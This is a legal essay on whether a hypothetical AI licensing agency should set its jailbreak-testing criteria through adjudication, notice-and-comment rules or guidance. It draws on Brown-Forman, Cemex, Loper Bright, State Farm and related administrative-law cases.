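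### The disagreement over Loper Bright

The majority several times cited *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference. Under *Chevron*, courts had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. McKeague relied on *Loper Bright* mainly for its instruction that courts must fix the boundaries of the authority Congress delegates, and he treated the line between rulemaking and adjudication as one of those boundaries. He also doubted that the Cemex standard was consistent with the longstanding preference for elections, but left that question for another case.

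Judge Andre Mathis, in dissent, thought that *Loper Bright* changed little. In his view, the Board did not need deference to its reading of an unclear provision, because Congress had expressly given it the power both to make rules and to decide cases, and the Supreme Court had long left the choice between them largely to the Board. *Loper Bright* also requires courts to respect such a delegation while ensuring that the agency stays within it. Mathis has the stronger argument, because *Loper Bright* did not overrule *Chenery* or *Bell Aerospace* and contains no test for telling a rule from an order.

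*Loper Bright* would matter more to an AI agency when a court interpreted the words "reasonable assurance". In that case, the Supreme Court recognized that Congress sometimes leaves an agency some discretion by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". A court would probably decide for itself the limits of the phrase, for instance whether the agency may consider the risk that someone steals the model as well as the risk of jailbreaks. Within those limits, it would ask only whether the agency had sensibly explained its choice of 1,000 hours. The court would do the same whether the agency set the number in a rule or in an order.

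### Mathis's case for the Board

Mathis noted that the Supreme Court had refused to make the agency proceed by rule in *Chenery*, *Wyman-Gordon* and *Bell Aerospace*. He took a much simpler test from those cases, which was whether the agency had applied the new policy to the party in the case. The Board had done so to Cemex but not to the employers in *Excelsior*. He did not mind that the policy would govern many later cases, because precedents always do, and he cited a 2023 D.C. Circuit decision that gave this little weight.

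He also disputed the majority's account of the case. The Board's general counsel, who prosecutes cases before it, had asked for a new standard in Cemex and the company had argued against it, so the Board was ruling on a question the parties had raised. He thought the standard was less mechanical than the majority suggested. The Board would still consider the number and severity of the violations, how many workers they affected and how close the vote had been. One of its administrative judges had refused a bargaining order where the violations were "isolated and minimal".

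The majority did not decide whether the Board could apply the standard to Brown-Forman's earlier conduct. Mathis did, using the Sixth Circuit's three-part test, which weighs the parties' reliance on the old law, the effect of retroactivity on the statute's purpose and any injustice. He found no real reliance, because no earlier law had allowed the company to buy off a union campaign. The Board had only imposed a heavier remedy for conduct that was already unlawful. An AI developer that had tested its model for 600 hours would have a more sympathetic case against retroactivity, since it would have broken no law.

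Mathis's test is easier to apply, but it is too easy to satisfy, because an agency could add a general code to any order as long as it also stated the result for the party in the case. The majority's test prevents that, but it requires judges to decide what an agency needed to resolve a dispute. Agencies, like courts, often give two reasons for one result, and it is not obvious that the second is always illegitimate. The strongest fact against the Board was its own statement that the new standard changed nothing for Cemex.

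### What happened after the decision

On May 11, 2026, the Board asked all the active judges of the Sixth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's decision conflicted with Supreme Court precedent and restricted the Board's main procedure for making policy (Dinsmore, *NLRB Asks Sixth Circuit to Revisit its Rejection of Cemex*). The union also asked for rehearing (Mealey's, *Rehearing Of Split 6th Circuit’s Grant Of Distiller’s NLRB Review Petition Sought*, 2026). Brown-Forman replied that the decision had created no conflict with other courts (Mealey's, *Distiller Objects To Rehearing Of Split 6th Circuit’s NLRB Review Petition Grant*, 2026). On June 23 the court declined to rehear the case (Mondaq, *Cemex Bargaining Orders Survive Two Appeals But Cemex Fate Remains Insecure*).

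Other courts have avoided the question. In Cemex's own appeal, the Ninth Circuit's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026) enforced the bargaining order under the old *Gissel* test. The two judges in the majority said in a footnote that they did not need to reach the new standard and that doing so would delay the case. Their decision, first issued in April and amended on July 1, is unpublished and sets no precedent. Judge Richard Clifton dissented because the Board had claimed to agree with a finding that its administrative judge never made. He also found the majority in *Brown-Forman* more persuasive than the dissent. The Supreme Court later declined to hear Cemex's challenge, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*. In June the D.C. Circuit also upheld another of the Board's orders on *Gissel* grounds alone,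 as Mondaq notes.

The majority's requirement binds courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Mondaq also notes that, outside those states, the Board may choose not to follow a single appeals court's ruling. An AI agency could try the same, but this would be risky if developers could choose where to sue.

### Other limits on lawmaking by order

Mathis wrote that the majority had cited no case in which a court struck down a policy made by adjudication because it was really a rule. *Ford Motor Co. v. FTC* (1981) comes close. The Federal Trade Commission had ruled against Francis Ford, an Oregon car dealer that credited borrowers with the wholesale value of their repossessed cars, minus its costs, then sold the cars at retail and kept the difference. The Ninth Circuit set the order aside, reasoning that an agency may use adjudication to enforce existing law against particular violations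 but must make a rule to change the law and set standards of widespread application. Dealers elsewhere followed similar practices, and the commission already had a rulemaking on credit practices under way.

Francis Ford was a party and the order applied to it, so the case would have come out differently under Mathis's test. The decision is also hard to reconcile with *Bell Aerospace*, which had allowed the Labor Board to settle the status of buyers across American industry through individual decisions. Later Ninth Circuit panels have been more cautious. In *Pfaff v. HUD* (1996), the court described the likely abuse as a combination of a radical departure from the agency's earlier reading, heavy good-faith reliance, fines or damages, and a broad, prospective standard. The agency's first denial of a license to A would involve only the last of these.

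Gary Lawson and Joseph Postell (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*. Lawyers usually read the 1947 decision as general permission for an agency with both rulemaking and adjudicatory powers to make law by either method. Lawson and Postell think this reads too much into the decision. They argue that lawmaking by adjudication raises serious constitutional problems of due process and delegation of legislative power, at least when the agency's order deprives somebody of life, liberty or property. An agency that creates a norm and applies it to past conduct in one order acts as both legislature and judge, and it penalizes people under a norm that did not exist when they acted.

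The qualification about life, liberty and property would cover revoking A's license more easily than refusing a first one. But A could answer that the licensing statute took away its liberty to release a model, and that the agency is deciding whether to give it back. The delegation objection is also awkward for them as an argument for rules. If "reasonable assurance" delegates too much legislative power to an agency, it does so whether the agency writes a regulation or decides a case.

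A reply in the *George Washington Law Review* argues that courts should review the agency's reasoning rather than restrict its choice of procedure. *Allentown Mack Sales & Service v. NLRB* (1998) is an example of such review. The Board allowed an employer to poll its workers about a union if it had a reasonable doubt about the union's support, but in practice the Board demanded much stronger evidence than that standard implies. The Supreme Court held that an agency must apply the standard it announces. An AI agency that announced a 1,000-hour requirement and then licensed a favored company on 600 hours without explanation would lose for the same reason.

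Reviewing an agency's reasoning has an advantage over the majority's test in *Brown-Forman*, because judges do it in every case and need not work out the agency's motives. It would also stop many bad criteria, such as a 1,000-hour figure that the agency could not justify. However, judges would examine a record that the agency and the applicant had made and that outsiders had no right to add to. The majority's concern in *Brown-Forman* was that the Board had denied the public the chance to contribute.

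### Petitions for a rule

A company that wants a criterion in advance can ask for one, because the APA requires each agency to let interested persons petition for a rule. *Coinbase v. SEC* (2025) shows what such a petition can achieve. In July 2022 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, asked the SEC to write rules on when digital assets count as securities and how issuers and exchanges could comply. It complained that the SEC was instead applying old law to a new industry through enforcement actions, and in June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase. The SEC denied the petition in a short letter in December 2023, explaining that it disagreed that existing law was unworkable, had other priorities and wanted to keep its discretion over timing.

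In January 2025 the Third Circuit held that these reasons were too conclusory and told the SEC to explain itself better. It declined to order a rulemaking and rejected Coinbase's argument that the SEC had to make a rule because it was already pursuing the industry through individual cases. Judge Stephanos Bibas, concurring, was much harsher about the lack of fair warning.

Developer B could likewise petition the AI agency to fix the number of testing hours by rule, and so could a group that wanted a higher number. The agency could refuse because it had reviewed only two models and wanted more experience, and a court would very probably accept that reason if the agency gave some detail. Coinbase waited about two and a half years for a court order requiring a better explanation. Few AI companies could plan a release around a wait that long, although a petition might be a useful way to give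 the agency evidence early.

### Applying labor decisions to licenses

Part of the reasoning in *Brown-Forman* depends on labor law. The labor statute lets the Board issue orders that undo the effects of a violation, but the Supreme Court has held since 1940 that the Board may not impose remedies simply to deter others. The majority relied heavily on that limit when it rejected the Cemex standard. A licensing agency, by contrast, decides whether an activity will be safe enough, so a criterion about future risk does not suggest that the agency has gone beyond the case before it.

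The rest of the reasoning could apply to any agency, because McKeague drew it from the APA's definitions and from *Chenery*. In *Chenery*, a company was asking for permission and nobody had broken a law, so licensing falls well within the principle that a policy made in a case must help to decide the case. A long-lasting condition on A's license would be harder to place, because it works much like a rule although the APA counts it as adjudication.

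The new agency would also lack the Labor Board's history. The Board has made nearly all its policy through adjudication, and Mathis relied on that practice. Its cases usually have a union or a group of workers on the other side from the employer, so somebody argues against each party's preferred standard. In a license proceeding, A might face only the agency's staff, and nobody would argue that 1,000 hours was too few. A court might reasonably scrutinize a general criterion from such a proceeding more closely, though existing law does not clearly require it to. The Supreme Court left a licensing version of the question open in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a case about flavored e-cigarettes.

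All of this assumes that Congress gives the agency both powers. If the AI statute required the agency to set its testing standards "by regulation", an order announcing the 1,000-hour test would fail even if the agency had tied it closely to A's facts. If the statute gave the agency no power to make binding rules, the agency would have to work through orders and guidance, and a court could hardly fault it for not making a rule.

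### The dilemma between Developer A and Developer B

Suppose A's independent testers have spent 600 hours on its model and found no universal jailbreak. A year earlier, agency staff told A in a letter that 600 hours would probably be enough, but the agency's head has since concluded that 1,000 is the right number. If the agency applies the new number to A, it upsets A's reliance on the letter. If it exempts A and announces the number for B and everyone after, it does what the NLRB did in *Excelsior*.

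Applying the number to A is legally safer. The criterion would decide A's application, which would satisfy both the majority and the dissent in *Brown-Forman* if the agency also explained why A's case called for it. On the simple model used earlier, a safeguard that yields one universal jailbreak per 200 hours would pass a 600-hour test as often as one that yields one per 334 hours would pass a 1,000-hour test. The agency might say that the weaker safeguard is tolerable for a model sold to a few laboratories but not for A's, which A plans to offer to the general public. It might add that A's testers twice found prompts that defeated several of the safeguards at once. An order that cited only the agency's general worry about jailbreaks would be much more vulnerable.

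The letter strengthens A's complaint, but the burden on A is still small if the agency holds the application open while testers add the missing 400 hours. A's reliance would be serious if A had signed contracts that depended on a release date.

Announcing a 1,000-hour criterion in A's case but excusing A from it is risky. Black's view in *Wyman-Gordon* would support it, since the agency would be excusing A only because of the letter, but he spoke for only three justices. The announcement would probably not bind B on its own. B could argue that the agency had licensed a competitor on 600 hours, and the agency would have to defend the 1,000-hour criterion from the beginning in B's case. The agency would do better to license A without announcing a number and to warn B informally that it expected to ask for more than 600 hours.

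The agency could also make the mistake that the Board made in *Cemex*. Suppose A's testers had found a universal jailbreak after 40 hours. The model would fail with or without a passage about 1,000 clean hours, so that passage would be unnecessary to the denial. A would have no reason to challenge it, because A would lose anyway. B might challenge it years later, as Brown-Forman challenged the *Cemex* standard, and by then several licensing decisions might rest on it.

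A conditional license would avoid most of these problems. The agency could license A's model immediately for use by vetted customers, on condition that independent testers complete the remaining 400 hours before A opens the model to the public. The 1,000-hour test would then apply to A and help decide its application, while A would still get part of what the letter had led it to expect. If the testers found a universal jailbreak, the permission for public release would never take effect, and the agency would need to revoke the license only if it also wanted to stop use by vetted customers.

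## What fixing criteria by notice-and-comment rule involves

An agency that puts the 1,000-hour test into a legislative rule does not have to show that the test helped decide a case, so the objection that defeated the Cemex standard does not apply. But the agency must follow a longer procedure. The APA describes that procedure in a few sentences, and courts, Congress and presidents have added much to it.

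### The proposal and the evidence behind it

Agency staff do much of the work before the public hears of a rule. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, staff first gather information, set out options and get their managers' approval, then draft the rule and its supporting analysis. The AI agency would probably run trials at this stage. Suppose it hires testers to attack four models, and they find the first universal jailbreak in each after 350, 600, 800 and 950 hours. The staff propose 1,000 hours because every model had failed by then.

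The agency next publishes the proposal in the Federal Register. The APA requires it to cite its legal authority and give either the text of the rule or a description of the issues. Courts also expect it to disclose the evidence behind the proposal, largely because of the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed in. It relied partly on tests at a Pennsylvania plant, but when it proposed the limit in August 1971, it did not disclose where or how it had run them. Manufacturers got the details in April 1972, four months after EPA adopted the rule. An engineer then calculated that the kiln had emitted about 0.404 pounds per ton, not the 0.202 EPA had reported. If he was right, a plant EPA used to show the limit was achievable had exceeded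 it. The court sent the matter back so EPA could consider his analysis. EPA added it to the file without replying, and the court sent the rule back again. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

Disclosure would be harder for the AI agency than it was for EPA, because the AI agency's test records would contain working attacks. It could publish the hours, the testers' qualifications and the method of counting, and withhold the prompts. A court might well accept that, but the agency could not be sure. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the FCC had released staff studies with passages blacked out, and the D.C. Circuit required it to disclose more. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, objected that the *Portland Cement* doctrine, which requires such disclosure, had a "lack of roots" in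 any statutory text. *The Path Less Travelled* (2016), in the Virginia Law Review, likewise argues that the D.C. Circuit went beyond the APA and disregarded *Vermont Yankee* (1978), in which the Supreme Court barred judges from adding procedures that Congress had not required. Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court, so the disclosure duty may not last. While it stands, an agency that hid its test data would be taking a large and unnecessary risk.

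### Comments and White House review

The APA sets no minimum comment period, but an executive order that has governed White House review since 1993 recommends at least 60 days in most cases.

Both sides would criticize the four trials. A statistician could point out that the testers needed 675 hours on average to break a model. Under the simple statistical model used earlier, a fifth AI model with the same weakness would have about a 23 percent chance of surviving 1,000 hours of testing, and the agency would have to require about 2,000 hours to cut that chance to 5 percent. A developer might answer that two thirds of the recorded hours came from automated tools running overnight, so skilled people had broken every model within about 320 hours.

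The agency would have to respond to both comments, since either could change the number. Leventhal did not expect an agency to answer everything. A commenter must show why an alleged mistake might have affected the result, so the agency could ignore a complaint that one tester had recorded a single afternoon incorrectly. He also wrote that challengers may raise in court only the points they made to the agency. Developer B could therefore lose the chance to make in court any argument it had not raised with the agency.

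If the statistician persuades the agency to require 2,000 hours, the agency may need a second round of comments. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, notes in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that courts reject a proposal that did not adequately foreshadow the final rule. The agency could reduce this risk by proposing 1,000 hours and asking in the same notice for comments on any figure from 500 to 3,000.

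The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules twice, before the proposal and before the final version, and generally has 90 days each time. The review covers rules that would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year and rules that raise novel policy issues, so the jailbreak criterion would almost certainly qualify. GAO examined 12 rules that had gone through the office and found that 10 of them changed, five in the regulatory text. In one, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed how long makers of dietary supplements had to keep reserve samples, from three years to two.

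The office could press the agency to cut the testing hours in the same way. At 700 hours, a model as weak as the four in the trials would pass about 35 percent of the time, and the agency would have to justify that in court with its own reasons. Independent commissions such as the SEC used to be exempt from this review, but President Trump ordered them into it in February 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that had let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, *Federal Administrative Law*, 2026). The head of a new AI commission would now find it hard to refuse a change that the White House wanted. Another order, of January 2025, told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. It exempted rules on national security functions, which may matter for a new agency because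 it would have no existing rules to repeal.

### The final rule and review under State Farm

The APA requires a "concise general statement" of a final rule's basis and purpose. Agencies long ago stopped keeping these statements concise because judges look to them for the agency's reasons. Pierce complains that the statement in a major rulemaking runs to hundreds of pages.

The leading case on how judges review those reasons is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal safety officials had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under a new president, they dropped the requirement because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court set the repeal aside. All nine justices agreed that the officials should have explained why they did not require airbags instead.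 The Court held that a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to a difference of view or to expertise.

Under that test, the agency could not defend 1,000 hours by claiming that every weak model fails within that time, because its own data suggest that about a quarter would pass. It could say that it accepts that share because licensees must also monitor use after release and withdraw a model that someone breaks. It would have to address obvious alternatives that commenters raised, such as fewer hours for a model that only vetted customers can use. Judges would not require it to prove that 1,000 hours is better than 950.

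The same review protects the rule once it exists. A later administration that thought 1,000 hours excessive would have to give reasons for repealing the requirement, and a safety group that had commented could probably sue if the reasons were poor.

Losing a lawsuit over a rule affects more companies than losing one over a license. If a court sets aside the order against Developer A, only A benefits. But courts have long read the APA as allowing them to vacate a rule for everyone, and Hickman and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court left this power alone when it curbed nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). One developer's lawsuit could therefore remove the criterion for all five. Challenges may also come late. Since *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the usual six-year limit on suing starts when a rule injures the plaintiff, so a company founded in 2033 could challenge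 a rule from 2028. Congress could prevent that by setting a short deadline for challenges in the licensing statute.

### When an agency may skip the proposal

The APA lets an agency issue a rule without notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must publish the finding and its reasons. Courts usually want evidence of a specific danger that would grow while the agency waited.

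In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the government had good cause to skip notice and comment for rules that let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revoke the certificates of pilots whom security officials considered a threat. The government had issued the rules after the attacks of September 2001 to prevent more. The same court rejected a much weaker claim of good cause in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012). One engine manufacturer was about to run out of credits that let it sell engines above an emissions limit, and EPA had hurriedly adopted a rule that let the company pay penalties and keep selling. The court thought the rule served only to rescue the company from the results of its own choices.

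An AI agency would have a strong case for skipping notice and comment if testers found a method that bypassed the safeguards of every major model and gave real help with a weapon. Its case would be weak if it cited only the speed of AI development, because that reason would apply equally to every rule it wrote. Waiting six months after learning of the danger would also weaken its case.

Notice and comment also does not apply "to the extent that" a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. A testing requirement for a company that sells to the public is ordinary civilian regulation, even though frontier models have military uses. Some courts accept the foreign affairs exception only if public comment would cause definite harm abroad. The exception might cover a clause on sharing test results with an allied government, while the agency still took comment on the 1,000-hour requirement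 in the same rule. Congress can also create broader exemptions, and has largely exempted export controls from the APA.

### What a finished rule takes out of a license case

In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting* (1956), the Supreme Court let agencies use rules to narrow the issues in later license cases. The FCC had limited how many stations one company could own, and it turned down Storer's pending application for another television station because Storer was already at the limit. Storer argued that the communications statute entitled it to a full hearing first. The Court held that the FCC need not hold a hearing for an applicant that plainly fails a valid rule, as long as the applicant has a chance to argue for waiving or changing the rule.

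*Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) extended the idea to questions of fact. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition, applied for disability benefits, and the government had to decide whether enough jobs existed for someone with her abilities. Until 1978 it had relied on vocational experts, who testified case by case and sometimes disagreed. It then published a rule with tables that showed whether enough jobs existed for each combination of physical capacity, age, education and work experience. The Court upheld the tables because the number of jobs in the national economy is the same for every applicant. Campbell could still offer evidence about her own abilities and argue that the tables did not fit her.

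Under these cases the agency could reject B's application without a hearing if B submitted 600 clean hours and no reason for an exception. B could still dispute the facts about its own tests. Nuclear regulators used a rule this way in the 1970s to keep disputes about emergency reactor cooling out of individual license hearings. An AI agency would gain less from a rule than the Social Security Administration does, because Social Security decides an enormous number of disability claims and can settle a common question once for all of them. An agency with five developers would avoid perhaps four repetitions of the argument.

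A strict rule also needs a way to grant exceptions. WAIT, a Chicago radio station, could broadcast only in the daytime, because the FCC protected distant stations on its frequency at night. It asked for a waiver and offered to use a directional antenna to limit interference, but the FCC refused with little explanation. In *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), Leventhal sent the case back to the agency. He reasoned that an agency can apply a general rule strictly partly because it will consider exceptions, so it must take a well-supported request seriously. An applicant still faces a high hurdle, and an agency should grant a waiver only for reasons it can state and would apply to others. WAIT asked again and finally lost in 1972.

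If A plans to offer its model only to 40 vetted laboratories, it could ask for a waiver lowering the requirement to 500 hours. The rule should state what would justify a waiver, because otherwise waivers would allow the same favoritism as unexplained orders.

### How long a rule takes

GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had issued between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took about four years on average from the start of work, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample did not represent all agencies and found that agencies kept poor records of the time they spent. The FAA's rule on human space flight, which covered a young industry with few companies, took just under two years, making it one of the quicker ones.

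Workplace safety rules take longer to issue. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010.

Legal scholars call such delay "ossification", and many blame the procedures that courts, Congress and presidents have added since the 1970s. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, have tested that explanation and doubt it. Their *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covers all active federal rule-writing agencies, and *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) covers every notice-and-comment rule they could find from the Department of the Interior over four decades.

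| Study | Rules | Time from start of work to final rule | Time from proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, four agencies | 16 significant rules, 2006–2008 | About 4 years on average | Varied; 1 year for human space flight |
| GAO, OSHA | 58 significant standards, 1981–2010 | 7 years 9 months on average | 3 years 3 months on average |
| Wagner, Barnes and Peters, as reported by Pierce | 90 EPA rules | About 5.5 years on average | 1.5 years on average |
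| Yackee and Yackee, Interior | 2,718 final rules, 1950–1990 | Not measured | After 1975, 65 percent within a year and about 90 percent within two |
| Yackee and Yackee, all agencies | Rules from 1983 to 2006 | Not measured | Median of 12 months |

The median in the last row comes from The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013).

The studies' findings conflict less than the dispute between their authors suggests. The Yackees measure the time a rule takes from its proposal, and Pierce objects that this leaves out the longer part of the work. He also objects that they count thousands of routine rules, when ossification affects only the hundred or so high-stakes rules each year. Both criticisms are right for an AI criterion, since it would be new, expensive and contested. But Pierce concedes that nobody has systematically measured a large set of high-stakes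 rules, so his own claim rests on case studies.

The dispute over what causes delay matters more to Congress. The Interior Department's rules did slow down after 1975. About 90 percent had become final within a year before then, compared with 65 percent afterwards. Yet the department issued over 50 percent more rules a year and still completed 88 percent of its proposals, almost the same share as before. The National Park Service's final rules grew from an average of 849 words to 4,014, and the Yackees suggest that the public got better explanations as rules took longer. In their government-wide study, procedural requirements seemed if anything to speed rules up, although the effect may reverse for proposals that have been pending a long time. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), a study of 150 EPA rules found barely any link between White House review and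 how long rules took. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), in the Journal of Politics, presents delay as partly a tactic, with agencies hurrying when the political climate is favorable and waiting when it is not.

Pierce's favorite example of speed gives his argument little support. In 1852 Congress created a board to make safety rules for steamboat boilers and license the people who ran them. The board faced almost no required procedure and no court review, yet it needed up to five years to do what was necessary to reduce explosions. That work was a whole safety program rather than a single rule, but the example suggests that much of the time goes into learning what works.

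OSHA's record suggests that deadlines speed up rulemaking somewhat. When a statute or court order set a timetable, the agency took about 55 months to issue a standard, roughly half as long as for its other standards. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of deadlines, since there were only nine such standards and Congress exempted at least three of them from some procedures. An AI agency starting from scratch, with a deadline, five regulated companies and strong political support, would do well to finish a rule in two years, and three or four years would be normal.

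### Three years of AI progress

A common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that this length doubled every 4.2 months at an 80 percent success rate. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gave roughly four months.

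If the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, it would grow 512-fold during a three-year rulemaking. Systems that could do one-hour tasks when the staff began their trials would be succeeded by systems that could do tasks of about 13 working weeks when the rule took effect. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and task length doesn't measure how hard a model is to jailbreak. But it matters for the criterion because a jailbreak of a more capable model gives an attacker more help, and better systems can search for jailbreaks themselves, which would make 1,000 human hours a less meaningful quantity.

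Tests can also become too easy to be useful. Epoch AI, a research institute, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent. By September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored about 98 percent, Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That took about 14 months, less time than the space flight rule took. If an agency had proposed in July 2025 to require extra safeguards for any model that solved half of those problems, it might well have still been reading comments when the leading models reached that score.

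The agency may base its criteria on projections, within limits. The cement manufacturers argued that EPA could not set a limit that existing plants failed to meet. Leventhal disagreed because the statute concerned future plants, but he wrote that a projection must be reasonable and cannot rest on a "crystal ball" inquiry. He also allowed less room for prediction when a standard takes effect at once. A forecast of jailbreak methods three years ahead would be hard to justify as reasonable.

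### Faster rules and rules that expire

An interim final rule takes effect on publication, and the agency takes comments afterwards. This would save perhaps a year on the first set of criteria. The agency needs good cause or express permission from Congress, and the public may wait a long time for a response to its comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without a proposal. In its sample, agencies had asked for comments on 77 such rules but never replied or followed up on 26 of them. While the public waits, developers build their testing around the interim number, which makes everyone reluctant to change it. Congress could address this by making interim criteria expire after 18 months unless the agency has replaced them with a final rule.

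A narrowly drawn emergency power may go unused. OSHA can issue temporary standards for grave dangers, but GAO reported in 2012 that OSHA had not done so since 1983 because the evidence required under the statute was too hard to assemble. In November 2021, OSHA issued a temporary standard requiring Covid vaccination or testing at large employers, and the Supreme Court blocked it two months later.

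A sunset date would end an obsolete criterion without anyone having to repeal it. But if the 1,000-hour rule expires after two years and its replacement takes three, the staff must begin the second rule a year before the first takes effect, when they have learned nothing from it. If they start later, the agency will have only "reasonable assurance" and its earlier decisions to rely on until the replacement is ready. A sunset also weakens the protection of *State Farm*, because an administration that dislikes the rule can let it lapse without giving a reason. A duty to review the number every two years would avoid that, and EPA officials told GAO that a similar duty in the Clean Air Act had helped them keep making progress on standards.

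The agency could also leave the technical detail to engineers outside government. Federal law encourages agencies to use standards from private bodies, and a rule can incorporate one by reference. For example, the rule might require developers to test "in accordance with" a published jailbreak protocol. But the regulations of the Office of the Federal Register limit incorporation to the edition that the office approved. If the private body publishes a better protocol, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its rule.

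OSHA's experience shows how criteria fixed by rule can become outdated. Congress let the agency adopt existing consensus standards without public comment in its first two years, and hundreds of its requirements still draw on about 200 of them. GAO found that the vast majority had never changed, despite decades of new technology and machinery. AI tests need correcting much sooner. In June 2026, less than a year after the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark appeared, Epoch corrected that tier in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A rule that incorporated the 2025 version would have required developers to keep using it despite the errors.

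For uncontroversial updates, agencies sometimes use a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date unless somebody submits a significant objection. An agency could adopt a new edition this way if it only fixed errors. But if the edition raised the hours from 1,000 to 2,000, any one of the five developers could block the rule by objecting, and the agency would have to go back to an ordinary proposal.

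## Guidance documents and when they become binding rules in disguise

The agency could avoid a blocked update by publishing the 1,000-hour test as guidance. If testers then broke a model after 1,500 hours, the agency could raise the figure to 2,000 the following week, and no developer could stop the change by objecting. But it could not treat the figure as settled when it decided an application. Agencies often try to change guidance quickly and still treat it as binding, and courts have spent about fifty years working out how to tell when they do.

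### Explaining the law and announcing a policy

The APA exempts two kinds of guidance from notice and comment. In an interpretive rule, an agency explains what it thinks a statute or regulation already requires. In a general statement of policy, it announces how it plans to use a discretionary power.

| Document | Example for AI licenses | Notice and comment | If Developer A disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
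| Interpretive rule | "Deploying" a model includes publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | No | The agency must persuade a court that its reading is right |
| Policy statement | The agency will ordinarily accept 1,000 clean hours | No | The agency must defend the figure in A's case |
| Legislative rule | An applicant must submit 1,000 clean hours | Yes | The agency may hold A to the figure unless A earns a waiver or a court sets the rule aside |

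Under *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), an agency can change an interpretive rule without notice and comment. In 2006 the Labor Department advised lenders that they did not have to pay overtime to typical mortgage loan officers. In 2010 it took the opposite view without asking for comments. The D.C. Circuit had long required notice and comment when an agency reversed a settled reading of its own regulation. All nine justices rejected that requirement because Congress had exempted interpretive rules from notice and comment, and an agency needs no more procedure to change a rule than to make it. The Court added that interpretive rules lack the force of law, although courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation.

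The AI agency could not safely call 1,000 hours an interpretation of "reasonable assurance". In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a dealer kept lions and tigers behind a six-foot perimeter fence. The department's regulation required facilities strong enough for the animals in them, and officials had written in an internal memorandum that dangerous animals needed an eight-foot fence. Judge Richard Posner held that the department should have used notice and comment. Nobody could derive eight feet from the regulation, because a slightly higher or lower fence would have served the regulation's purpose as well. The same is true of 1,000 hours, so the agency would have to present the figure as policy.

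The D.C. Circuit gave the standard account of policy statements in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1974). During a natural gas shortage, the commission had announced which customers it thought pipelines should cut off first. It had not asked for comments, but the court upheld the statement because the commission still had to consider each pipeline's plan in a separate proceeding. The court wrote that an agency applying a policy must defend it "just as if the policy statement had never been issued".

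### Signs that a document binds

Courts do not rely on the label an agency gives a document. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit asked whether a statement had a present binding effect and whether it left officials genuinely free to exercise discretion. FDA had announced that it would treat corn with more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison that molds produce, as adulterated. The court held that the announcement was a legislative rule, partly because FDA had written it in mandatory language.

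State offices issue air pollution permits to power plants and factories, and EPA can object to those permits. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the court set aside EPA's guidance on when states should require more monitoring of emissions, even though its last paragraph said the document was only guidance. The court held that an agency's document is binding in practice if officials treat it as controlling in the field, base enforcement on it, or lead permit offices to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. An AI agency's guidance would have the same problem if its intake staff returned every application with fewer than 1,000 hours.

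The D.C. Circuit has not always given so much weight to practical pressure. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), it upheld EPA guidance on coal mining permits. Kavanaugh, writing for the court, accepted that companies might feel pressure to comply, but he thought the document's legal effect mattered most. Companies could ignore the guidance, and officials could not deny a permit for failure to follow it. A developer that sued over the 1,000-hour guidance as soon as it appeared would therefore probably lose, but its chances would improve once the agency had denied several applications.

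### A model that EPA would not discuss

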